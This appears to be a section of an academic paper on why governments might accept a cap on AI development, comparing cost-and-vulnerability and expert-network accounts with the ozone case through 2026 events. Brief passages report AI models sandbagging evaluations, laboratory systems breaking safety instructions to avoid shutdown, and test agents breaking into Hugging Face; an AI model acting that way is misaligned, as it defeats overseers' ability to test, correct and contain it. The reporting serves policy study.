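- *Accidents:* an AI system fails at a task that people have handed over to it.
- *Loss of control:* an AI system acts against its instructions and people cannot stop it.

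Some familiar harms from AI don't support the case for a cap. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A cap would not prevent this mistake, but better models might.

For AI, the abatement cost is the revenue, economic growth and military advantage that a state gives up by accepting the cap. Revenue is the easiest of these to approximate. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and other countries have 10 per cent. By its count, American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

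Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measure cost relative to national income. Dividing each country's share of AI by its approximate share of world income gives a comparable figure, where 1 is the world average.

| | Share of world income | Share of computing power | Share of notable models | Computing relative to income | Models relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 75% | 55% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
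| China | about 17% | 15% | 33% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Everyone else | about 58% | 10% | 12% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The United States has a high cost on both measures. China is slightly below average on computing power but nearly twice the average on models. The computing figure leaves out clusters that researchers don't know about, and it assigns machines to countries by location, not ownership.

Growth is much harder to estimate. The UN panel could not say with confidence whether the time AI saves on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it also offers no estimate of the military advantage a state would give up, which may be the largest loss for the United States and China.

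### A provisional classification

How widely people use AI is a rough indicator of exposure to accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the most capable general-purpose models, reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

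Weak defences may matter more when AI is misused. The UN panel considers poorer countries disproportionately vulnerable because they have fewer means of limiting the damage. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training text.

Loss of control is different because there is no obvious reason for the harm to stay in the country where it began. In the ozone case, existing skin cancer rates indicated which countries had more to lose, however much ozone loss was forecast. There is no comparable indicator for loss of control, so the table treats every state as equally exposed.

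The ratings below are my own. I used notable models to measure cost and chose Ethiopia to represent the state without frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. I also assumed that China uses AI widely.

| State | Cost of the cap | Class by use of AI | Class by weak defences | Class if everyone fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Intermediate | Dragger | Intermediate |
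| China | High | Intermediate | Dragger | Intermediate |
| European Union | Low | Pusher | Bystander | Pusher |
| Britain | Low | Pusher | Bystander | Pusher |
| Ethiopia | Low | Bystander | Pusher | Pusher |

Every state changes class at least once as the indicators change. If computing power measures cost, China also drops to low cost and becomes a pusher or a bystander. The United States is not a pusher on any of these indicators, which is about the firmest result of the exercise.

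The low ratings for Europe are less certain. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so Britain would lose jobs and research while much of the lost profit would be American. The Netherlands has ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips. Taiwan has no leading AI developer, but its largest chip maker, TSMC, would lose orders under a cap. If AI greatly raises growth, every country that uses it widely would bear an economic cost from the cap, which would make the European Union and Britain intermediates.

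The last column depends most on experts. A government that dismisses loss of control has no reason to use that column, and one that takes the danger seriously will hardly care about the other two. So even classifying by cost and exposure requires judging whom the government believes.

### The cost depends on what rivals do

A country that gave up CFCs reduced damage to the ozone layer even if no other country followed. It might lose sales to foreign competitors, as American strawberry growers feared they would, but it did not expect to fall behind militarily. A state that holds back on AI while its rival carries on may fall behind in both trade and weapons, and the rival's system may still cause the harm it was trying to avoid.

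This can be written as a condition. Let B be the damage that a government expects the cap to prevent if both sides keep to it, and R the revenue and growth it gives up. A is what it loses if the rival cheats and pulls ahead, and q is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the rival will comply. If we assume that a cap broken by the rival prevents no damage at all, the government joins when

qB > R + (1 − q)A

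Suppose that R is 3 and A is 20.

| Confidence in the rival (q) | Expected cost | Expected benefit if B = 10 | Expected benefit if B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8 | 16 |

Now suppose scientists publish a finding that doubles the expected damage from 10 to 20. At a confidence of 0.5, the government still refuses to join. At 0.6, it joins because of the finding, and at 0.8 it would have joined anyway. Evidence of danger therefore changes the government's position only if the government already trusts its rival to some extent, so the science alone doesn't explain why the same report persuades the government in one year and not in another.

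The assumption is pessimistic, since one reckless developer may be less dangerous than two. A government could also limit its losses by leaving the treaty when it discovered cheating. But the basic difficulty remains that what a government expects to lose through restraint depends partly on how honest it thinks the other government is.

### Verification and substitutes

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise. It raises q, and early detection of cheating also reduces A, because the cheat has less time to get ahead. In the example, better inspection that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 would win the government's support without any new evidence of danger.

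Hydrocarbon substitutes for CFCs lowered R, because a spray-can maker that switched to them paid less for its propellant whatever its competitors did. Verification does not change R, so even with perfect inspection, a government would not pay 3 for a cap that it expects to prevent only 2 in damage.

The closer equivalent of a substitute would be powerful AI that is safe by design, which companies could sell while complying with the cap. The Decoder quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, as saying that new systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No such product is on the market, and the UN panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model implies that if someone invents such a product, American and Chinese resistance should fall, much as DuPont's did.

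Inspectors would have some advantages. Two countries host about 90 per cent of known large-scale computing power, and at several steps in the AI chip supply chain a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. Chip suppliers could also refuse to sell to countries outside the treaty, as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade CFCs with outsiders. This would put more pressure on a country that imports its chips than on the United States, where NVIDIA designs most of them.

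But counting chips would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to answer each question. A state could therefore obey a limit on training and still produce a more capable system. Inspectors would also have to test the models, but some models can tell when they are being tested. They could do badly on purpose, or a developer could instruct them to. Developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

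Companies searched for CFC substitutes because they expected to sell them. It is less clear who would make money from AI verification, so governments or charities would probably have to pay for much of the research. Scientists including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have asked governments, philanthropists and companies to finance global funds for AI safety and verification (Fortune, 2024). Their proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

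### Haas's four criteria

AI researchers as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because some want to build more powerful systems quickly while others want to stop. A smaller network that includes Bengio and Hinton comes closer to being an epistemic community.

1. *Values.* Members of this network put preventing severe harm ahead of rapid progress, and many have said so in public.

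2. *Causal beliefs.* They believe that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, rejects their fear that AI could threaten human existence.

3. *Tests of validity.* This is the network's weakest point. Researchers measure AI mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A model may have seen the answers in training, and many benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. Atmospheric chemists disagreed about ozone forecasts, but the chlorine they measured could not recognise their instruments.

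4. *Policy aim.* In October 2025 hundreds of people called for a halt to work on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at many tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). They included politicians, entrepreneurs and artists, so the signatories as a group look more like a campaign than an epistemic community. Even their aim was open to interpretation. The Decoder quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supported the statement, as saying that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

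The network therefore meets the first two criteria and, in outline, the fourth, but does not clearly meet the third. Haas's test of how experts respond to contrary evidence is hard to apply. If several more generations of AI caused no disaster, a member could withdraw the warning or say that the dangerous generation had not arrived yet.

Haas would also ask where the members work. Britain is the clearest example of a government working closely with them. It commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat is partly housed in the government's AI Security Institute, according to IISD. But the UN panel says that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in AI. An expert network can hardly take control of policy from inside ministries where none of its members work.

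### Agreement on capabilities, danger and policy

Experts agreed on the damage methyl bromide caused but still argued about the remedy. For AI, it helps to separate three questions on which experts might agree.

Experts agree most about AI's capabilities to date. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. It also cites research finding that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Experts do not agree on how capabilities will develop. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Governments have little reason to accept a cap if they expect a plateau, and little time to negotiate one if they expect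 progress to accelerate.

Experts agree more about some dangers of AI than others. Hardly anyone disputes that criminals already use AI for scams and cyberattacks. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the UN panel describes the extent of that risk as poorly understood. The evidence on loss of control comes partly from laboratories, where AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio is about how far this behaviour would carry over to more capable systems in ordinary use.

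Experts agree least on policy, and the two main scientific assessments are not meant to produce agreement on it. Bengio's team makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The October 2025 statement did call for a policy, but it was not a finding of either body.

Members of the CFC network knew what they wanted governments to do before they knew how much damage to expect. AI researchers know a good deal about what their systems can do but have not agreed on a remedy. Cross's hypothesis about cohesion suggests that a network needs a united policy aim to have influence. If so, AI researchers should currently have more success persuading governments to study AI than to limit it.

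Some of the apparent agreement also comes from how the assessments are made. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, as saying that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included. A report written under this rule will contain mostly points of agreement, even if its authors disagree about much else. The panel also says that its members do not necessarily endorse every point.

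### Experts employed by the firms

In 2025 companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models, so many of the people who best understand the newest systems work for firms that a cap would restrict. The UN panel found that developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Scientists outside an AI company may be unable to examine its latest model at all, whereas ozone scientists did not have to work for DuPont to measure the stratosphere.

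The direction of the bias is not obvious. A company may play down danger to avoid rules, exaggerate what its product can do to impress investors, or even favour strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. An employee's warning is most credible when acting on it would hurt the employer, as when company scientists warned about ozone. A claim that the employer's next model will be astonishing is less credible, even if it comes with a warning.

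The ozone treaty suggests that industry experts are more helpful when their companies have something else to sell. AI companies currently have no safe substitute for more capable models, so their staff are in a position closer to that of staff at the methyl bromide producers.

The *International AI Safety Report* limits this influence while still drawing on the companies' knowledge. None of its listed writers gives a frontier developer as an affiliation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept. This process limits the companies' influence over the wording more than over the evidence, because reviewers from outside the companies still cannot see results that a company does not share.

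### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel by resolution on 26 August 2025 to produce annual scientific assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and limited its work to non-military uses. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*), and the 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States and China, which together have 90 per cent of the known computing power, have two members each, or a tenth of the panel in total. The panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

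The United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour on 12 February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to WTOP (2026).

The American delegate called the panel and the annual UN talks it informs a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also objected to any attempt to stifle technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition". Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect a similar objection from a state for which regulation is costly.

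The rest of the vote fits their model less well. China's cost is also high on one of the two measures above, yet it supported the panel. Paraguay has no frontier developer to protect. Ukraine supported the panel in principle but abstained because it suspected the Russian-nominated member of a conflict of interest. These votes are weak evidence about the cap, because a scientific panel costs a government almost nothing. China asked the panel to prioritize helping countries build their own AI capacity, which is a request for access to the technology, not for restraint.

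The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Governments control it less tightly than they control the IPCC. They appointed its members but do not negotiate its wording, and the members have promised to take no instructions from them. The same is broadly true of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its advisers, nominated by 29 countries including China and Britain but not the United States, gave only technical feedback. If either group's advice failed to change any government's position, it would be unfair to explain the failure by saying that the group merely spoke for governments.

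The two assessments also have some people in common. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The overlap makes it harder for opponents to use one official report against another, as they did with ozone in the early 1980s. It also lets critics point out that Bengio has publicly called for a halt to some of the work he is assessing. Robert Watson had a similar double role in the ozone case, and governments still used his joint report.

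### Predictions

Researchers should fix the definitions now so that the two accounts can be tested. *Support* means proposing, sponsoring or voting for a binding treaty text that forbids training or releasing AI above a stated level of capability. The *network* is everyone who wrote or advised on either assessment and had publicly called for binding limits by the end of 2026. A government counts as having a network member inside only if that person held an advisory or regulatory post there before the government changed its position.

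The first date is May 2027, when the next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a UN meeting in New York, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The last date is when the current members' terms end.

| By | Cost-and-vulnerability account | Expert-network account |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2027 | Neither the United States nor China supports a limit that has no means of checking the other's compliance | Governments with network members inside ask for stricter limits than governments with similar costs and exposure but no members inside |
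| 31 December 2027 | Within the European Union, France (home of the AI developer Mistral) and the Netherlands ask for weaker limits than members with no large AI or chip company | Within the European Union, the strictest demands come from governments with network members inside, whatever companies they host |
| 11 February 2029 | The United States or China supports a limit only after a joint trial of verification or the arrival of a safe substitute | At least one government that had opposed binding limits supports one after network members inside persuaded its officials, with no fall in cost, side payment or change of ruling party |

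The first prediction about the United States and China is the least informative, because Haas could also expect Washington to refuse. A government that voted against a scientific panel is unlikely to give the panel's members much say in its policy. But if either country supported an unverifiable limit, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would have been wrong about one of the two states that matter most.

Comparing European Union members is more useful. They share much of their AI law and receive the same scientific reports, but they differ in which companies they host and whom they appoint. If the French government included network members and still asked for weak limits, that would count against Haas. The cost-and-vulnerability account would be in doubt if France asked for strict limits despite hosting Mistral.

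It is quite possible that nobody will propose a binding text by 2029. Researchers would then have to compare what governments say at the UN meetings, which is weaker evidence because a government can speak in favour of restraint without committing to it.

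## Which AI evidence has moved governments so far

Governments have changed their positions on AI several times since 2023, but none of these changes has led to a treaty limiting which models companies may train. Most produced declarations, voluntary agreements or promises to keep talking, which a government can accept without deciding whether it believes the experts.

A change in a government's position supports Haas's explanation if it followed advice from experts who already had government posts or access to officials. It supports Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's explanation if it followed a change in the harm the state suffers or in the cost of preventing it, or if the government accepted only cheap measures. The reasons officials give are useful but not decisive evidence, as with Kawashima's interviews on climate policy.

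| Occasion | Evidence available | Position before | Position after | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Researchers' public warnings; a British government paper on the risks | Britain promised light regulation; the United States relied on companies' promises; the European Union was negotiating its AI Act; China called for human control of AI | All four signed a declaration on possible catastrophic harm | No |
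| Paris summit, February 2025 | First *International AI Safety Report* | The United States and Britain had signed at Bletchley | Both refused to sign; China and the European Union signed | No |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Second edition of the report | The United States opposed global governance of AI | The United States, Britain and China signed a declaration; the American objection remained | No |
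| Mythos, April to June 2026 | British tests of an AI model's hacking ability | The United States wanted as few rules as possible | It invited developers to let agencies assess models, and reportedly required export licences for some | Assessments no, licences yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face | The United States relied on voluntary assessments | Six companies promised controls and outside audits | No |
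| Washington summit, September 2026 | The same | The United States and China had no regular AI talks | They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Reports of Chinese access to American chips | The United States had approved some chip sales to China | It restricted the renting of chips abroad | Yes |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Computer outages of disputed cause | Trump rejected new guardrails | He promised "joint guardrails" with China | No |

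### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Britain changed course quickly in 2023. In March its government published a white paper that promised not to rush into new AI laws. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives then signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on the dangers of the most capable models. Neither the cost of regulating AI nor the damage AI did in Britain changed much in those three months, so the shift fits Haas's account.

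The timing of the appointments fits the epistemic-community explanation less well. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written about the dangers of a race to build powerful AI, became head of Britain's AI taskforce after Sunak announced the summit, and Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board in September. From those posts they could influence what the summit discussed, but not the decision to hold it.

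At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not require anyone to act on that danger. Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate, so his government had changed its view of the danger more than its view of what to require of companies.

The United States went further at home two days before the summit, when President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The order, like American membership of the Paris Agreement, rested on the president's authority alone, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

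The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the Bletchley summit. Less than three weeks after the summit, France, Germany and Italy asked that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a young developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. All three governments had just signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, so their resistance to binding rules is good evidence for Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation. But the final Act imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the interests of the European Union's three largest economies cannot explain.

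Governments had better evidence by the time of the Paris summit, because the first *International AI Safety Report* had come out less than two weeks earlier. The United States and Britain nevertheless refused to sign the closing statement. The new American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The change of president explains the timing of the American refusal better than high abatement costs do. A state with high costs would be expected to raise Vance's objection, but American costs were also high in 2023, when the United States did sign.

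Britain gave a different reason, that the Paris statement did too little to address global governance and national security. Objecting that a text is too vague does not mean rejecting the experts, though Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

The United States signed the summit declaration in New Delhi, but its delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary and largely about sharing AI's benefits, so the signature is not evidence that the US government had become more worried. The summit texts did not become stricter between 2023 and 2026, even though the evidence of danger improved.

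### The American response to Mythos

Before April 2026, the Trump administration was trying to remove rules on AI. A December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

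In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model, made by Anthropic, was the first in the institute's tests to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Anthropic had already described the model's hacking abilities and restricted access to it.

The White House had wanted as few rules as possible, but it responded within two months. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, helped lead the response and implemented an executive order signed in June. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes the order as an attempt to give the government more visibility into models before their release. The order set up voluntary assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take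 Center Stage in 2026*.

Both accounts can explain this change. Officials could understand a break-in to a computer network without a theory of AI, and American banks and agencies have many networks that could be attacked. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta can therefore argue that perceived vulnerability rose and that the government chose a remedy that cost companies little.

Haas can point out that much of the evidence came from government specialists with their own tests, which the wider AI network lacks, but those specialists worked for the British government. Cairncross was a former Republican Party official, and senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him. To credit the experts, a researcher would need to find out who explained Mythos to Cairncross, and whether that person relied on the British tests or on what Anthropic had reported.

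One American measure was apparently binding. Mills writes that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The article appeared on a small news site, so its details need to be checked against the department's letter. If they are right, the government made Anthropic restrict foreign access to the models but relied on voluntary cooperation to check their safety at home.

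### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal OpenAI test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Much of the earlier evidence on loss of control came from laboratories, but in this case the agents attacked an outside company. On the cost-and-vulnerability account, such direct harm should influence a government more than a test result does.

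Members of Congress reacted first. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

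As introduced, the bill might not have covered the break-in. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors had probably drafted most of the bill before news of the break-in.

The break-in cannot have prompted the FRONTIER Act either, because that bill to oversee the most capable AI grew out of a June draft. But the incident may have influenced later versions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models.

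The White House took more than two months and asked for less. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the promises. At the launch Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). At about the same time Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, although leading executives were urging caution.

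The accord is the kind of response Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect from a state with high abatement costs. The companies agreed to paperwork and oversight, and none of them had to give up a model. They could also use the accord to argue against stricter rules in Congress, whether or not anyone intended that.

### AI and trade on the same agenda

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed that the American and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

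By the end of that week, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not make clear which incidents would qualify. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

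American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, when Biden was president. That week's talks under Trump were therefore partly a restart, although China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

The agreement also came two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system. His speech cannot have prompted Bessent's proposal, because Bessent had already pressed for the channel in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend. The July break-in is a more likely cause, since governments have more reason to set up an incident channel after a serious incident. Only records of how the American proposal came about could show whether Bessent had the break-in in mind.

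Both governments also wanted a successful summit for reasons unrelated to AI. Their meetings in May and September produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Washington they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Adding an AI dialogue to the summit required little of either government. If the channel survives a collapse of the trade truce, that would be evidence that they want it for its own sake.

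Haas would also ask which office controlled the talks. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also negotiate about minerals and tariffs, and a finance ministry is not an obvious place to find AI researchers. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could bring together government testers from both countries, much as UNEP's workshops did for ozone scientists.

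Xi's remark in Washington that AI must always stay "under human control" does not show that experts influenced him, because the Chinese government had already used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Bengio had told the Security Council much the same thing the day before Xi spoke, and Roytburg treats Xi's remark as an echo of the UN speakers.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

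Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session by the November deadline.

Bessent announced the main result on television the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

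In November 2024, long before the Mythos tests or the break-in, Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could evidently reach such an understanding without either event. The 2026 version covers more kinds of operation but doesn't oblige either army to give up a weapon, so governments would accept it under almost any estimate of the danger.

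Trump's change of tone that week is harder to explain. On 19 November he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

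New evidence can hardly explain a change within a day. The two statements may be compatible, if Trump objects to global rules but not to a deal between two countries. Domestic politics also pushed in this direction. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could call this concern higher perceived vulnerability, but they would have to show that voters feared the models rather than the data centres' noise, pollution and water use.

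### Binding rules aimed at China

The firmest American rule of the autumn came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Washington was therefore not offering access to chips in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI, although looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. China may still have hoped to prevent further restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* gives this as a reason for Trump's unusually warm welcome.

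The rule also put trade at risk. The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes an earlier understanding that the United States would hold back new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. The administration accepted that risk to slow a rival, but it had not accepted a comparable risk to limit its own companies' models.

Rivalry alone does not explain the timing. The two countries were just as much rivals in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for those sales and was one of Trump's main advisers on AI. In late October 2026, allegations of Chinese spying involving someone close to Huang damaged his position, and officials who wanted tighter controls gained influence.

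This fits Haas's general point that a government's policy depends on whom its officials listen to. But Huang was selling the chips he advised on, so he was more like the French CFC producers on European delegations than an atmospheric chemist at NASA.

Chip controls could make a treaty to limit AI either easier or harder to reach. In the earlier example, the United States has a confidence (q) of 0.6 that China will comply. It refuses the treaty because its expected cost of 11 exceeds its expected benefit of 6. The cost consists of 3 in lost revenue and growth, plus 8 from the 40 per cent risk of losing 20 (A) if China cheats and pulls ahead.

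Suppose the controls leave China so short of chips that A falls to 5. The expected cost is then 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and the United States joins. But if the controls also damage relations so that q falls to 0.5, the expected benefit drops to 5 and the cost rises to 5.5, so the United States refuses again. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but his argument addresses only A and omits q.

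### Scoring the record

| Step | What officials cited | Expert-network account | Cost-and-vulnerability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Experts' warnings | Partly fits: the warnings came first, but the posts came later | Fits weakly: signing was cheap |
| Dispute over the AI Act, 2023 | The cost to European developers | Does not fit the three objectors | Fits the objectors but not the outcome |
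| Paris, 2025 | Cost and rivalry in the American case, a vague text in the British one | Does not fit | Fits the American refusal but not its timing |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Shared benefits | No evidence either way | Fits weakly: signing was cheap |
| Mythos, 2026 | A demonstrated threat to networks | Partly fits: the tests were expert, but their route into the White House is unknown | Fits |
| White House accord | A preference for voluntary measures | No evidence either way | Fits |
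| US–China dialogue | Incidents and misunderstandings | No evidence either way | Fits weakly: the step was cheap and trade was on the agenda |
| Chip rule | Rivalry | Fits only if a chip seller counts as an expert | Fits the aim but not the timing |
| Shenzhen | Human control, and a technology that "may be too super" | No evidence either way | Fits the military understanding but not the promised guardrails |

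The cost-and-vulnerability account does better in this table, but several of its correct predictions were easy. Any government can easily sign a declaration that requires nothing, so predicting that it will sign is a weak test. The American order after Mythos is more informative, because the same administration had recently been trying to remove rules. So is the objection of France, Germany and Italy to binding duties, because it came soon after they had formally accepted the experts' description of the danger.

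Haas's column has blanks partly because of the available sources. Newspapers report what ministers say at summits but seldom who briefed them beforehand. Haas drew his evidence for the Mediterranean from more than ninety interviews, and nobody has yet published anything comparable on the officials who dealt with Mythos.

### Warnings and outages

Some of the strongest public warnings changed no government's position. On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. The warning should have been unusually credible because those rules would restrict their own companies, although Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could comply with them most easily. On 24 September Trump wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

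Pakistan objected at the same meeting for a different reason. Its foreign minister supported human control of AI but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan has no leading AI company that would lose revenue under a cap on new models, but it fears losing access to other countries' technology, a potential loss that counts of models or computing power do not measure. China has appealed to this fear with a new AI cooperation organisation of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

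American legislators have not yet moved the administration. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged it to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of much more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, but Congress was still debating much milder bills.

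Computer outages in November at air traffic control, Chase Bank, Microsoft and the National Security Agency put politicians under more immediate pressure, although AI may not have caused them. Hindustan Times attributes recent outages to software patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the failures to each other or to an attacker, according to the Associated Press's *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). The transport secretary later blamed a badly configured router for the halt in air traffic.

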